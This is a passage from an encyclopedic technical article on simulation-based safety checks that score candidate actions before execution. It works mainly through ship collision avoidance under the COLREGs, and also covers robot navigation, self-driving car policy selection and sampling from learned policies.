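# Simulating candidate actions as a safety check before execution

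## What the check does and where it came from

Simulating candidate actions before execution is a safety technique for ships, robots and other automatically controlled agents. The agent quickly simulates a few possible next actions, each under several assumptions about how its surroundings will behave, and scores each simulated run for danger. It then carries out the action with the lowest score. A few seconds later, it measures its surroundings again and repeats the procedure. Engineers developed the technique in most detail for collision avoidance at sea, and much of its vocabulary comes from that work. Researchers have since tried it on robots with learned control policies and on software agents driven by language models.

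### One pass through the loop

Suppose a ship is steaming north at 10 knots and another ship, 8 nautical miles dead ahead, is steaming south at 10 knots. If neither alters course, they will meet in 24 minutes. The ship that runs the check is called *own ship*, and anything it must avoid, including the other ship, is called an *obstacle*.

The check first measures the present state, which consists of own ship's position, speed and heading, and the obstacle's position and velocity. It then compares a finite set of *candidate actions*, which can be single actions or short plans. One of these is the *nominal action*, what own ship would do if there were no hazard, which here is to keep course and speed. Other candidates might be turning 30 degrees to starboard (right), turning 30 degrees to port (left), or stopping the engine.

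The simulator then runs each candidate. One simulated run of one candidate is a *rollout*. Every rollout starts from the present state and covers the same stretch of future time, the *prediction horizon*. The rollout of the nominal action ends in a collision. For the starboard turn, assuming that own ship turns at once and holds the new course, simple geometry gives a *closest approach* of about 2.1 nautical miles, which is the smallest distance between the two ships during the encounter.

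That figure also depends on the other ship carrying straight on. In a *perturbed scenario*, the designer changes a rollout's assumptions about other vessels, the weather or the sensors to represent uncertainty. If the other ship turns 30 degrees to its own port side at the same moment, the two ships collide after about 28 minutes. Each candidate needs several rollouts because it can look safe in one and end in a collision in another.

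The check uses these results to give each candidate a *hazard score*, where lower is safer. Own ship carries out the candidate with the lowest score, but only for a few seconds before the check runs again with new measurements. Much of the protection comes from this repetition. If the other ship turned to port, radar would show the turn within minutes, long before the collision that the rollout predicted, and own ship could still respond.

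Control engineers call the general pattern *model predictive control* (MPC). The controller predicts ahead with a model, carries out the first step of the best plan, then predicts again from new measurements. Conventional MPC uses a numerical optimiser to search a continuous range of plans, whereas this check compares a short list of candidates.

### Planner, selector and gate

Simulating ahead does not in itself make a system safe, because the protection depends on how the system uses the results. A planner uses rollouts to do the task well, such as arriving on time with little fuel, and may weigh danger against other goals. A *selector* always returns the candidate with the lowest hazard score, even if that score is high. A *gate* can reject a proposed action, then either request another or fall back on a *backup action*, a prepared manoeuvre such as braking to a stop.

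A selector and a gate behave alike as long as some candidate is safe. If every rollout ends in a collision, a selector picks the action with the least bad collision, while a gate refuses them all, and a refusal is only as good as the backup action that follows it. A ship that stops its engine still drifts while the other vessel keeps coming, so there is a good case for a selector at sea. The case for a gate is stronger where waiting has few drawbacks and harms nobody.

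*Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (2016), by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, describes a ship system that works as a selector. It accepts the nominal action when the predicted hazard is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it picks the least hazardous alternative, however high the hazard. Johansen and colleagues deliberately treat safety constraints as penalties in the score so that the system can still return the best available action when a collision seems unavoidable. The score also penalizes leaving the nominal course and speed, which makes the system a little like a planner.

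### The trial manoeuvre on ships' radar

Ships' officers could test a turn on a screen decades earlier. An automatic radar plotting aid is a computer that tracks the echoes of other ships and works out how close each will come. *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPA)* (1979), a recommendation from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, included a "trial manoeuvre" function. The equipment had to simulate the effect of a manoeuvre by the officer's own ship on all tracked targets while still updating the real information about them. The officer started the simulation with a spring-loaded switch or a function key, and the display had to mark it clearly, presumably so that nobody would mistake it for the real picture.

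Later standards made the simulation more realistic. IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995) added the option of a delay before the manoeuvre, so that an officer could test a turn to be made some minutes later, but left the simulation of own ship's handling optional. IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment* (2004), which applies to radar installed from July 2008, requires the trial manoeuvre to include own ship's dynamic characteristics. The simulation therefore has to account for the fact that a large vessel cannot turn on the spot. The trial manoeuvre must also offer variable course and speed and a countdown to the manoeuvre. The 2004 resolution requires it only on ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and above.

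The trial manoeuvre shares the core of the later method, simulating an action before carrying it out, but the officer has to propose the candidate actions, usually judge them one at a time, and decide what distance is safe. The radar projects the other ships along straight lines at their present speed and does not run perturbed scenarios.

Even this limited prediction has a sizeable error. One of the test cases in the 1979 standard has the geometry of the encounter above, with own ship making 10 knots and a target 8 nautical miles ahead that closes at 20 knots. After three minutes of steady tracking, IMO allowed an error of up to 0.5 nautical miles in the predicted closest approach, at 95 per cent probability. That error is tolerable if the predicted distance is 2.1 nautical miles, but not if it is half a nautical mile. In its 2004 resolution, IMO adds that accuracy may drop significantly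 during or shortly after a manoeuvre by either ship. This is when an officer would most like to rely on the prediction.

### From mobile robots to ships

Mobile robots got an automatic version of this check in the 1990s. *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1997) describes a method derived from the robot's motion dynamics. A wheeled robot chooses a forward speed and a rate of turn, and holding both constant moves it along an arc of a circle. The method considers only the pairs that the robot's motors can reach within a short interval (the "dynamic window") and discards those whose arcs run into something. It then picks the remaining pair that scores best on a combination of progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996, *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision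 Avoidance*).

The dynamic window acts as a gate when it discards arcs that would collide, and largely as a planner when it scores the rest. Fox and colleagues tested it on a physical robot, RHINO, which ran at up to 95 centimetres per second in places with people moving about. In *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, Ögren and Leonard (2002) call the scheme safe by construction, but point out that one can construct cases in which the robot never reaches its goal. *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach* (2024) still counts it among the most commonly used methods of local navigation.

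Ships are harder to predict because they respond slowly, wind and current push them about, and other vessels may or may not follow traffic rules. Johansen and colleagues turned to MPC because it can handle all of these in one model. MPC usually relies on a numerical optimiser, which in a crowded encounter may take too long or settle on a plan that is only better than similar plans. For example, it may choose to pass just astern of one ship when a much safer plan lies on the other side of the traffic. To avoid both problems, the researchers compared a finite list of plans, so the program finds the best one after a known number of evaluations. That plan is guaranteed to be the best only among those listed, and only according to the simulator's predictions.

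Johansen, Cristofaro and Perez, in *Ship Collision Avoidance Using Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control*, a companion conference paper, set out how the parts fit together:

- A mission planner supplies the nominal path, as a series of way-points, and the nominal speed. It works from electronic charts and weather forecasts.
- A sensor-fusion module combines radar, the position reports that larger ships broadcast by radio and, where fitted, lidar and cameras. It delivers the best estimate of each obstacle's position and velocity, with the uncertainty.
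- The collision avoidance system runs the check. Its main output is a course offset and a propulsion command, and it can also sound alarms for other ships.
- The autopilot adds the offset to the course that would follow the planned path, and moves the rudder accordingly.
- An operator control centre, aboard or ashore, lets people monitor the system and intervene.

The check sits between the mission planner and the autopilot and passes on two numbers. A shipowner can therefore add it to an existing autopilot, and no one has to plan the way back after an evasive turn, because the autopilot steers for the original path by itself once the offset returns to zero. The drawback is that the autopilot would also act on an offset of zero if the check failed silently, and the ship would then follow its nominal path into any obstacle there. Fault diagnosis at the operator centre is one defence against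 this.

Unlike the RHINO trials, the tests in the two ship papers were all simulated. The selection logic worked in a range of encounters, including some with eight obstacles that changed course and speed at random, but the simulations cannot show how well the predictions hold for a real hull in real weather.

### The collision rules

A manoeuvre calculated to be safe can still be wrong because the other ship expects a different one. Those expectations come from the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. In the encounter above, a turn to port gives the same closest approach as a turn to starboard, but the rules require the turn to starboard. If both ships follow the rules and turn 30 degrees to starboard, the closest approach grows from 2.1 to 4 nautical miles.

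Six of the rules matter most for the check. The outline below follows NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026) for Rule 8 and the appendix by Johansen and colleagues for the others.

| Rule | Situation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Any action to avoid collision | Act in ample time and pass at a safe distance. Make the change large enough for the other vessel to notice. Slow down or stop if necessary. |
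| 13 | Overtaking | The overtaking vessel keeps out of the way. A vessel is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam. |
| 14 | Head-on, both under power | Both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. |
| 15 | Crossing, both under power | The vessel that has the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way. |
| 16 | The vessel that must give way | Take early and substantial action. |
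| 17 | The vessel with the right to stand on | Keep course and speed if possible. If it must act, avoid turning to port for a vessel on its own port side. |

Rule 8 requires a vessel to keep checking the effect of its action until the other vessel is past and clear, which the loop does through its repeated measurements. A vessel should also avoid a succession of small alterations under this rule, but a program that reconsiders every five seconds could easily produce one. Johansen and colleagues therefore add a penalty for departing from the previous command, so that the ship changes its manoeuvre only when this significantly reduces the hazard.

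### What the method presupposes

The simulator must run much faster than real time. Johansen and colleagues regard 52 candidates as a minimum, and a horizon of half an hour is long enough to contain the meeting in the example. Finishing all 52 rollouts within five seconds means simulating nearly 19,000 times faster than the events themselves, before adding any perturbed scenarios. This is easier for ships than it sounds, because a ship moves slowly, a few equations describe its motion, and a computer can run the independent rollouts in parallel.

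A fast simulator doesn't help if its predictions are wrong. *Simulator fidelity* is how closely the predictions match what happens in the conditions where the agent uses the check. Poor fidelity can produce a *missed hazard*, an unsafe action that the simulator predicts to be safe.

The check also needs data on the present state. Johansen and colleagues assume it has a list of obstacles with their positions and velocities, a chart of fixed hazards, the ship's own position and motion, and estimates of wind and current. They consider satellite positioning, which is typically good to 10 metres or better, accurate enough, but warn that jamming and deliberate deception can cause larger errors. A small boat that the sensors never detect is a worse problem, because it will be missing from every rollout, even those that vary the course and speed of the listed vessels.

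Finally, the candidates must be few enough to enumerate. Ships suit the method unusually well because a course offset and a propulsion setting cover most of what a ship can usefully do. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings for each has ten million possible actions at each step, so its designer would have to leave out nearly all of them. Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that the short list restricts even a ship's freedom of action, and that the designer has to choose it carefully.

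## Choosing the candidate actions

The check can only return an action that is on its list. Suppose the designer of own ship's check had listed only speed commands (keep speed, slow down, stop, reverse). In the head-on encounter, keeping speed leads to a collision after 24 minutes. Slowing to 5 knots delays the collision to 32 minutes, and stopping delays it to 48. No command on this list prevents the collision as long as the other ship holds its course, even if the simulator is perfect and there is open water on both sides. Adding a 30-degree turn to the list gives the check an action that avoids the collision.

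A longer list is therefore safer in principle, but each action requires at least one rollout, and the check has only a few seconds. The designer has to choose which actions to simulate.

### The 52 ship manoeuvres

Johansen and colleagues define each candidate by a course offset and a propulsion command. The offset takes 13 values, from 90 degrees port to 90 degrees starboard in steps of 15. The propulsion command takes four: nominal speed, slow forward, stop and full reverse. This gives 13 × 4 = 52 candidates. Zero offset at nominal speed is the nominal action, and the other 51 are evasive manoeuvres.

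In the head-on encounter, if own ship immediately turns by an offset angle θ and holds the new course at nominal speed while the other ship carries straight on, their closest approach is 8 × sin(θ/2) nautical miles. This occurs after 24 minutes, whatever the angle.

| Course offset, to either side | Closest approach (nautical miles) | Own ship's distance from its planned path at that moment (nautical miles) |
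|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30° | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 45° | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 60° | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 75° | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 90° | 5.7 | 4.0 |

If own ship must pass at least 1.5 nautical miles away, a turn of 22 degrees would be enough. Because the list goes from 15 to 30 degrees, the ship turns 8 degrees more than it needs to and ends up about half a mile further off its path. In open water, this extra distance doesn't make the turn less safe.

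When other vessels block most courses, however, the safe ones may form a narrow opening between two that are dangerous. With steps of 15 degrees, the list is certain to include a course through the opening only if the opening is at least 15 degrees wide. If it is 10 degrees wide and could lie anywhere, the list misses it one time in three. At a range of 4 nautical miles, 15 degrees spans about a nautical mile, so the check could overlook a gap that an officer would consider usable. Johansen and colleagues expect a finer set to help when there are many obstacles, because the ship could find a smooth way out instead of making an emergency stop, but they don't measure how much it helps. Steps of 5 degrees would give 37 offsets and 148 candidates, which would take a little under three times the computation.

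The propulsion commands matter less often. In all the researchers' simulations with a single obstacle, own ship kept its nominal speed, so the 13 candidates at that speed would have been enough. This is partly because the researchers tuned the score to prefer a change of course to a loss of speed, in line with Rule 8. But in one of the crowded simulations, an obstacle changed course and speed and began to cross own ship's path. Avoiding it by steering would have required a very large turn, so own ship slowed and eventually stopped to let it pass.

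The number 52 also somewhat overstates the variety of the candidates. A rudder deflects the water flowing past it, so a course offset has less effect as a ship slows. Half of the candidates combine an offset with stopping or reversing, and many of these probably end up in much the same place. The set also contains no way to speed up and no turn beyond 90 degrees, so a ship would have to turn back in stages. Johansen and colleagues recommend as many candidates as computing time allows.

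### Why course offsets work well

A course offset can describe half an hour of steering with one number, because the autopilot moves the rudder until the ship is on the new course and then holds that course. A fixed rudder angle is hardly ever a sensible plan, since a ship that holds its rudder at 10 degrees for half an hour goes round in circles. To represent an ordinary evasive turn, a list of rudder angles would need sequences, such as putting the rudder over, waiting, bringing it back and steadying the ship. Johansen and colleagues consider it highly useful that each of their candidates is a meaningful action even when the ship holds it for the whole prediction horizon.

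A zero offset returns the ship to its path, so the list also doesn't need separate candidates for the way back, which would have to vary with the ship's distance from the path.

The drawback is that each candidate's effect depends on the autopilot. A common type of autopilot steers back towards the path more sharply the further the ship is from it. The tangent of the correction angle is the ship's distance from the path divided by a fixed look-ahead distance. With a constant offset of 30 degrees, the ship moves away from the path until the correction also reaches 30 degrees, then runs parallel to the path at about 0.6 look-ahead distances to one side. If the look-ahead distance is one nautical mile, own ship passes the other vessel at roughly 0.6 miles rather than the 2.1 miles in the table, which assumes a fixed course. The rollout therefore has to include the autopilot as well as the hull.

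### Plans with more than one step

Each of the 52 candidates is a single command held to the end of the horizon. A plan could also change command once, for example by turning 30 degrees to starboard for 15 minutes and then returning to the path. With 52 choices before the change and 52 after it, there are 52² = 2,704 plans. A second change raises the number to 140,608. These counts assume the changes come at fixed times, and allowing other times would multiply them further.

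The simulator would have to run nearly a million times faster than real time to finish 2,704 half-hour rollouts in five seconds. A designer with that much computing power could instead use steps of 1 degree, which would produce only 724 candidates, and use the rest for perturbed scenarios or a more detailed ship model. Planned changes therefore have to bring a large benefit to justify the extra computation.

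The evidence suggests that simulating a sequence of commands usually offers little benefit over simulating a single command. *Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control with Different Numbers of Decision Steps* (2022) compares single-step and multi-step versions of the method in simulation. The original formulation allowed several commands in sequence, but earlier implementations had used only one. The study varied the number of decision steps, where they fell on the horizon and which actions were available at each. Situations in which the two versions differed significantly were hard to find, and the extra steps led to only minor improvements in very few scenarios.

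The likely reason is that the check runs again every few seconds. With a single-step check, a ship that turns to starboard now can return to its path a quarter of an hour later, when the other ship is clear, even though the return wasn't planned at the start. The extra step should matter when the first move is good only because of the second. For example, a turn towards a narrow channel looks bad if the rollout holds that course until the ship runs aground on the far bank. According to the study, further steps could bring additional benefits with other ways of describing the path, or with more certain predictions of what other ships will do. The study also suggests displaying multi-step plans to improve people's awareness of the situation. An operator who can see that the plan is to turn back after passing has less reason to intervene.

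### Candidates from what the vehicle can reach

The 52 manoeuvres are the same on every pass, whereas the dynamic window approach, the robot method from the 1990s, makes a new list each time from the robot's present motion. Suppose a robot is moving at 80 centimetres per second, can speed up or slow down by 50 centimetres per second every second, and chooses an action four times a second. Before the next choice it can reach any speed between 67.5 and 92.5 centimetres per second. Similar limits apply to its rate of turn, and the two ranges together make up the window.

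Fox and colleagues then keep only the pairs from which the robot can still stop safely on its arc. At 80 centimetres per second, the robot in this example needs 64 centimetres to brake. An arc that meets an obstacle after 50 centimetres allows at most about 71 centimetres per second, so the robot may take it only at the lower end of the window. Every remaining candidate leaves room to brake to a stop, so the robot doesn't need to find a backup action later. Stopping protects it only from stationary obstacles, not from a trolley that rolls into it.

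The approach works less well at sea. It assumes a constant rate of turn for the whole prediction, whereas ships normally turn and then steady on a new course. Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues (2019), in *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, also report trouble with radar. They had used a modified dynamic window on a fast 8.45-metre motorboat, and the noisy radar estimates of other vessels' speed and course made the boat change its planned manoeuvre again and again. Their replacement, which they have also tried at sea, still samples what the vessel can reach but links the samples into a tree of manoeuvres:

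1. From the boat's present speed and turn rate and the limits of its engine and steering, the program calculates the range of accelerations it can reach, both in speed and in turning.
2. It picks evenly spaced samples from this range, for example three for speed and five for turning, and combines them.
3. It shapes each sample into a short manoeuvre of about five seconds. A manoeuvre that begins on a straight course also ends on one, as is usual at sea, and other vessels can readily see the change.
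4. It repeats the procedure from the end of each manoeuvre, so that every branch splits into further branches.

In one example, Eriksen and colleagues allow five turns at the first level and three at each of the next two, with no change of speed. This gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 plans, each 25 seconds long. If they allowed five turns and five speed changes at all three levels, there would be 15,625 plans. They limit the number of plans by offering fewer choices at later levels, for example by permitting a change of speed only in the first manoeuvre. This makes sense because the boat carries out only the first manoeuvre before planning again, and the later ones mainly show whether it leads to a good outcome.

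Planned sequences may be more useful here than in the decision-steps study because other vessels' movements are fairly predictable over a horizon of only 25 seconds, and predictability is one of the conditions that study named. The algorithm is meant to work beneath a slower planner and deal with vessels that turn suddenly or that the radar detects late. *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (Eriksen and Breivik, 2019) develops a later version for autonomous surface vehicles (ASVs) and illustrates it with a tree that has the same branching but longer steps, so its plans cover 80 seconds.

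When the list of candidates is built from the boat's present motion, it may no longer include the plan the boat chose a moment ago, a problem the fixed ship set avoids. The boat could then switch plans only because its samples had shifted. To discourage this, Eriksen and Breivik penalise any candidate that departs from the current plan more than the closest available one does, with separate penalties for speed and course. The samples could also miss the manoeuvre that would take the boat back to its intended track, so the program calculates that manoeuvre and, if the boat can perform it, moves the nearest sample to match.

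### Whole behaviours as candidates

A self-driving car needs new commands for steering, throttle and brake 30 to 50 times a second. Ten seconds of driving therefore takes at least 300 decisions, and even with only three options for each, no computer could go through all the combinations. In *MPDM*, Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues instead use whole driving behaviours as the candidates, a method called multipolicy decision-making. A *policy* here is a controller that turns the current situation into commands, and each candidate policy produces one recognisable behaviour. The basic list has four: follow the lane at a safe distance from the car in front, change lane to the left, change lane to the right, and park. To overtake, the car can choose a lane change, then lane following, then a lane change back.

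About once a second, the program first removes the policies that don't apply, such as a lane change to the right when the car is already in the rightmost lane. It then simulates each remaining policy together with the nearby cars, which it assumes are following policies from the same list. It scores the simulated futures for progress, comfort and similar goals, and switches to the policy with the best score, which makes the program a planner in the sense used earlier.

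A few candidate policies can cover many situations because a policy reacts to what happens. A car with a lane-following policy brakes when the car ahead brakes, both in the rollout and on the road. The simulated traffic reacts as well. If the car is stuck behind a slow vehicle while another approaches in the next lane, a rollout in which the approaching driver holds a constant speed would rule out changing lanes. In Cunningham and colleagues' simulation, that driver slows down to make room, as most drivers would, so the lane change becomes possible, but it is dangerous if the real driver doesn't slow down.

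Choosing once a second is too slow for an emergency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore require every policy to produce a safe action at all times, regardless of what the selection program is doing. This moves much of the safety problem from selecting policies to writing them. If no engineer has written a policy for pulling onto the hard shoulder, the program can't select one, however many rollouts it runs.

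Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction*. Their program divides each nearby car's recent track into segments and works out which policy best explains each segment. A statistical test detects when no policy fits, for example because a car is swerving out of its lane or driving the wrong way, and the autonomous car's own policies can then respond to the anomaly. The test can show that the list of policies fails to describe what other drivers do, but not that the autonomous car lacks a manoeuvre it needs.

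The filter that removes inapplicable policies deserves as much scrutiny as the list. Galceran and colleagues use it to exclude unsafe behaviours as well as illogical ones, such as a lane change when the traffic isn't clear. This saves computing time, but if the filter removes a policy by mistake, that policy is never simulated, so a rollout can't correct the error.

The approach has spread beyond the original cars. In a later chapter, Cunningham and colleagues apply it to a robot that moves among pedestrians, and one of the robot's behaviours is following a pedestrian. *Autonomy at Scale* (2023), a white paper from the self-driving vehicle company May Mobility, presents multipolicy decision-making as the method in the company's driving software, but a vendor's description is not evidence of how well the method works.

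### Sampling from a learned policy

Many newer robots have a learned policy, which is a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error to turn camera images into movements. Such a network often produces a probability distribution over movements instead of a single movement. The designer can then draw ten or twenty samples from it and use them as the candidates. This avoids having to simulate all ten million possible actions of the seven-jointed arm, because the samples concentrate on movements that resemble competent behaviour.

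Candidate actions sampled from a single policy can all contain the same mistake. A robot that mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, for example, will propose many slightly different paths that all hit the glass. Suppose that 30 per cent of a policy's samples are unsafe, averaged over all situations. If the errors were independent, ten samples would all be unsafe only about 6 times in a million. But if every sample is unsafe in 30 per cent of situations and safe in the rest, which gives the same average, all ten will be unsafe 30 per cent of the time, and drawing a hundred would not lower that rate.

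Real policies presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. A designer can estimate where a policy falls by recording how often all its samples fail together, which can't be worked out from the average failure rate. Sampling more randomly makes the candidates more varied, but they mostly still reflect the same misunderstanding. It helps more to add candidates from another source, such as standing still, backing away along the path just travelled, or the proposals of a policy trained on different data. Each added candidate needs a reliable rollout, because it can do harm if the simulator is wrong about it.

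### Testing the set

Before running the whole system, a designer can check that the list includes the nominal action, which is what the agent would do without the safety check. If it is missing, the agent has to deviate even when there is no danger, and there is nothing to compare the evasive actions with. The ship set includes it, and so does the branching-course tree whenever the boat can perform the intended manoeuvre. With a learned policy, the designer should make sure the nominal action is among the samples, since random draws may leave it out.

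The list should include a backup action, or the system should have one ready outside the list. The ship set includes stopping and full reverse, and the dynamic window admits only motions that leave room to brake. The 45-plan tree would not meet this requirement because all its plans keep the same speed. Eriksen and colleagues use the tree only as an illustration, and their algorithm allows speed changes, but the example shows how easily a designer can exclude braking while trying to save computing time.

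Finding out how often a denser set would contain a much safer option takes more work. The designer can collect several thousand encounters, recorded or randomly generated, and run each one with both the working list and a far denser list, such as the 724 candidates with steps of 1 degree. This can be done ashore, where it doesn't matter if a run takes minutes. The designer can then count the encounters in which the denser list turns a near-collision into a comfortable pass. An average would hide these cases, since both lists contain an adequate action in most encounters. If the cases cluster in one type of situation, such as dense crossing traffic, adding a few candidates designed for that situation may work as well as using a finer grid everywhere.

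None of the ship studies described here includes such a count. The decision-steps study comes closest, but it mainly compares one-step plans with multi-step plans, not coarse lists with fine ones. A thousand extra samples from a learned policy would make a poor reference list because they could share the mistake of the first ten, so the designer would have to include movements from other sources. If the denser list contains every candidate on the working list and the same simulator scores both, the denser list can never appear worse. The designer therefore has to test the extra candidates outside that simulator to find out whether they are actually safer.

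## Simulating each candidate

The simulator has to predict what each candidate action would lead to. For a ship, each simulated run, or rollout, must model the ship's own motion, the autopilot and machinery that turn a command into motion, the wind and current, and the movements of other vessels. The designer also chooses how far ahead each rollout runs and how small its time steps are. A more detailed model, a longer rollout or smaller time steps all add computation, which leaves time for fewer rollouts.

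### The motion of own ship

Johansen and colleagues use a standard ship model with three degrees of freedom: the ship can move forwards or backwards, slide sideways, and turn. The model ignores rolling, pitching and heaving, which have little effect on where a ship will be half an hour later. It consists of two equations:

dη/dt = R(ψ)v + v_c

M dv/dt + C(v)v + D(v)v = τ + R(ψ)ᵀτ_w

Here η is the ship's position and heading, ψ is the heading alone, and v contains the forward speed, the sideways speed and the rate of turn. R(ψ) converts from the ship's own axes to compass directions, and R(ψ)ᵀ converts back. The upper equation updates the position from the velocity, and the lower one updates the velocity from the forces:

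- M is the inertia matrix. It contains the ship's mass and its resistance to turning, which are why a loaded tanker takes so long to slow down or begin a turn.
- C(v) contains the Coriolis terms. They appear because the model expresses velocity along the ship's own axes, which rotate during a turn. The ship's momentum still points in the old direction, so the hull slides towards the outside of the turn.
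- D(v) is damping, the resistance of the water. It grows with speed, and it slows the ship after the engine stops.
- τ is the thrust of the propeller together with the sideways force and turning moment of the rudder.
- τ_w is the force of the wind. The same wind slows a ship that heads into it and pushes a ship that lies across it sideways, so the model converts the force to the ship's axes.
- v_c is the current. It adds directly to the ship's motion over the ground, because v describes motion through the water.

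Wind and current matter most when the candidate action is to stop. An autopilot can usually correct for them while the ship is moving, but a stopped ship drifts. A current of 1 knot carries it half a nautical mile in half an hour, possibly onto a shoal that seemed far enough away in a rollout without current. In one of the simulations by Johansen and colleagues, own ship was overtaking a slower vessel while two others approached from each side in a wind of 5 metres per second. The check would have stopped the ship for a long time if its rollouts had left out the wind. Because they included it, stopping did not count as safe, and the check chose two successive turns to starboard.

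### From command to motion

The 52 candidates are course offsets and propulsion commands, whereas the equations of motion need forces. The rollout has to simulate everything in between, repeating four calculations at each time step:

1. The autopilot's guidance function works out the course that leads back to the planned path, and the program adds the candidate's offset.
2. The autopilot compares this course with the present one and sets the rudder. The rudder angle is a multiple of the course error plus a multiple of the error accumulated over time. The accumulated part lets the ship hold its course in a steady crosswind.
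3. Models of the steering gear and propulsion convert the commands into forces, including any delay before the machinery responds.
4. The equations of motion give the new position, heading and velocity.

A simulator that puts a ship on its new course instantly will overestimate how far it passes from other ships. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) limit a simulated 305-metre tanker to turning 0.0078 radians (about 0.45 degrees) per second, so a 30-degree turn takes 67 seconds. For a ship making 10 knots in a head-on encounter, turning at this rate instead of instantly reduces the closest approach by about 90 metres, as long as the ship finishes turning before the two meet. This makes little difference if the other ship is 8 nautical miles away, because the closest approach falls only from 2.07 to 2.02 nautical miles. If it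 is 1 nautical mile away, the closest approach falls from about 480 metres to 390.

### Predicting the other vessels

The simplest prediction is that other vessels will move in a straight line at constant speed, as the radar's trial manoeuvre assumes. This doesn't depend on what own ship does, so the program can calculate it once and use it in all 52 rollouts. Johansen and colleagues find it sufficient in many cases but potentially dangerous in some, such as when other vessels have to turn to avoid one another.

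On a river or canal, the banks make such turns easier to predict. Tran, Johansen and Negenborn (2023), in *A collision avoidance algorithm with intention prediction for inland waterways ships*, assume that every ship except a ferry travels up or down the waterway, along a line parallel to the channel. For each neighbouring ship, their program finds the nearest obstacle (another ship or shallow ground) on its present line. If the ship would reach the obstacle within the prediction horizon, the program predicts a change of line and gives each nearby line a penalty. The penalty rises with the line's distance and the number of obstacles on the way, and is higher if the move would break the head-on rule. Subtracting the penalty from 1 gives a certainty value, with a minimum of 0. The program then includes one or more of the most certain moves when it assesses own ship's candidates. Including more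 moves accounts for more dangers, but also makes own ship change line unnecessarily.

Predicting intentions helps in a simulated case where own ship is preparing to overtake two others. A third vessel sails parallel to own ship, outside its safety distance, and a straight-line prediction shows no danger. But an obstruction blocks the third vessel's line further on. Without the intention prediction, own ship moves to a line 60 metres from the middle of the waterway, the third vessel moves across to avoid the obstruction, and the two could collide. With the prediction, own ship takes a line 30 metres from the middle, and all the ships pass safely. Tran and colleagues illustrate the method with a few such cases but don't measure how often it predicts correctly.

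*Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (Jeong, Chadda and Quattrini Li, 2024) predicts only whether another vessel on open water will pass to the left or the right, because predictions of its exact path can be wrong by hundreds of metres, which is too much in crowded water. A neural network, trained on real and synthetic position reports, estimates the probability of each side from the last 10 seconds of reports. The planner then favours headings and speeds that change the bearing between the two vessels, which soon makes the passing side clear. If the bearing stays constant as they approach each other, they will collide.

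In simulations with 10 to 30 obstacles in an area 200 metres square, a 2.5-metre boat reached its goal without a collision or near miss in 95.9 per cent of runs. This was a modest improvement on the 93.6 per cent achieved without the neural network and the 92.6 per cent achieved when the planner ignored intentions. When Jeong and colleagues counted only physical contact as failure, every method they tested succeeded in more than 97 per cent of runs. They also recreated a 2015 collision off Japan with random predictions in place of the network's, and the simulated vessel still avoided the collision, though by a slightly smaller distance. This suggests that the rest of the planner provides much of the protection.

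Other vessels may also react to own ship. Krasowski and colleagues developed a traffic model in which each vessel identifies which collision rule applies and manoeuvres accordingly. There were no collisions in 2,000 dangerous encounters between two such vessels. But both vessels followed the same model, so the result doesn't show that a real crew would react the same way.

Using such a model inside the check would take more computation, because the other vessels would move differently in each rollout. With eight obstacles and 52 candidates, the program would have to simulate 416 obstacle tracks instead of eight. The check could also become less cautious than one that uses straight-line predictions. In a head-on encounter, the traffic model turns a vessel about 46 degrees to starboard. If the other ship in the running example made that turn at once, own ship could keep its course and speed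 and still pass 3.1 nautical miles away. The nominal action would then look safe, although Rule 14 requires both ships to turn and the ships would collide if the other crew did nothing.

Jeong and colleagues found that simulations in which some vessels cooperated by taking evasive action were not necessarily safer than those in which none did. They suggest that vessels avoiding one another as well as own ship may get in each other's way.

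### How far ahead to look

Johansen and colleagues recommend a horizon significantly longer than the time needed for a substantial change of course and speed, because the collision rules demand early action. The limits that Krasowski and colleagues set for their two simulated ships give an idea of how much this time varies:

| Manoeuvre | 175-metre container ship | 305-metre tanker |
|---|---|---|
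| Turn 30° | 17 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Turn 90° | 52 seconds | 3 minutes 21 seconds |
| Stop from the desired speed | 35 seconds | 9 minutes 13 seconds |

These are minimum times, since they assume that a ship reaches its maximum rate of turn or deceleration immediately.

A horizon that is too short can make an inadequate turn look safe. Suppose that own ship must pass at least 1.5 nautical miles from the other ship and the horizon is five minutes. The rollout of the nominal action first breaks this limit when the ships are about 3.2 nautical miles apart, nine and a half minutes before they would collide. In the rollout of a 15-degree turn, they are still 1.54 nautical miles apart after five minutes, so the turn looks acceptable, but the closest approach on that course would be only 0.4 nautical miles. Ten seconds later, the check would find the turn too small and choose a larger one, then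 probably another, which is the succession of small alterations that vessels should avoid under Rule 8. With a horizon of half an hour, the check would detect the danger at 8 nautical miles and could choose a 30-degree turn immediately.

Obstacles can also come within the horizon one after another. In one crowded encounter, Johansen and colleagues found that the check made poor early decisions because it did not yet include all the vessels that would matter.

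The drawback of a longer horizon is that predictions get worse with time. An error of half a knot in another ship's speed puts its predicted position off by a quarter of a nautical mile after half an hour, and a course error of 3 degrees at 10 knots has about the same effect. The other ship may also change course for reasons that own ship has no data on. Beyond some point, extending the horizon mostly adds false alarms.

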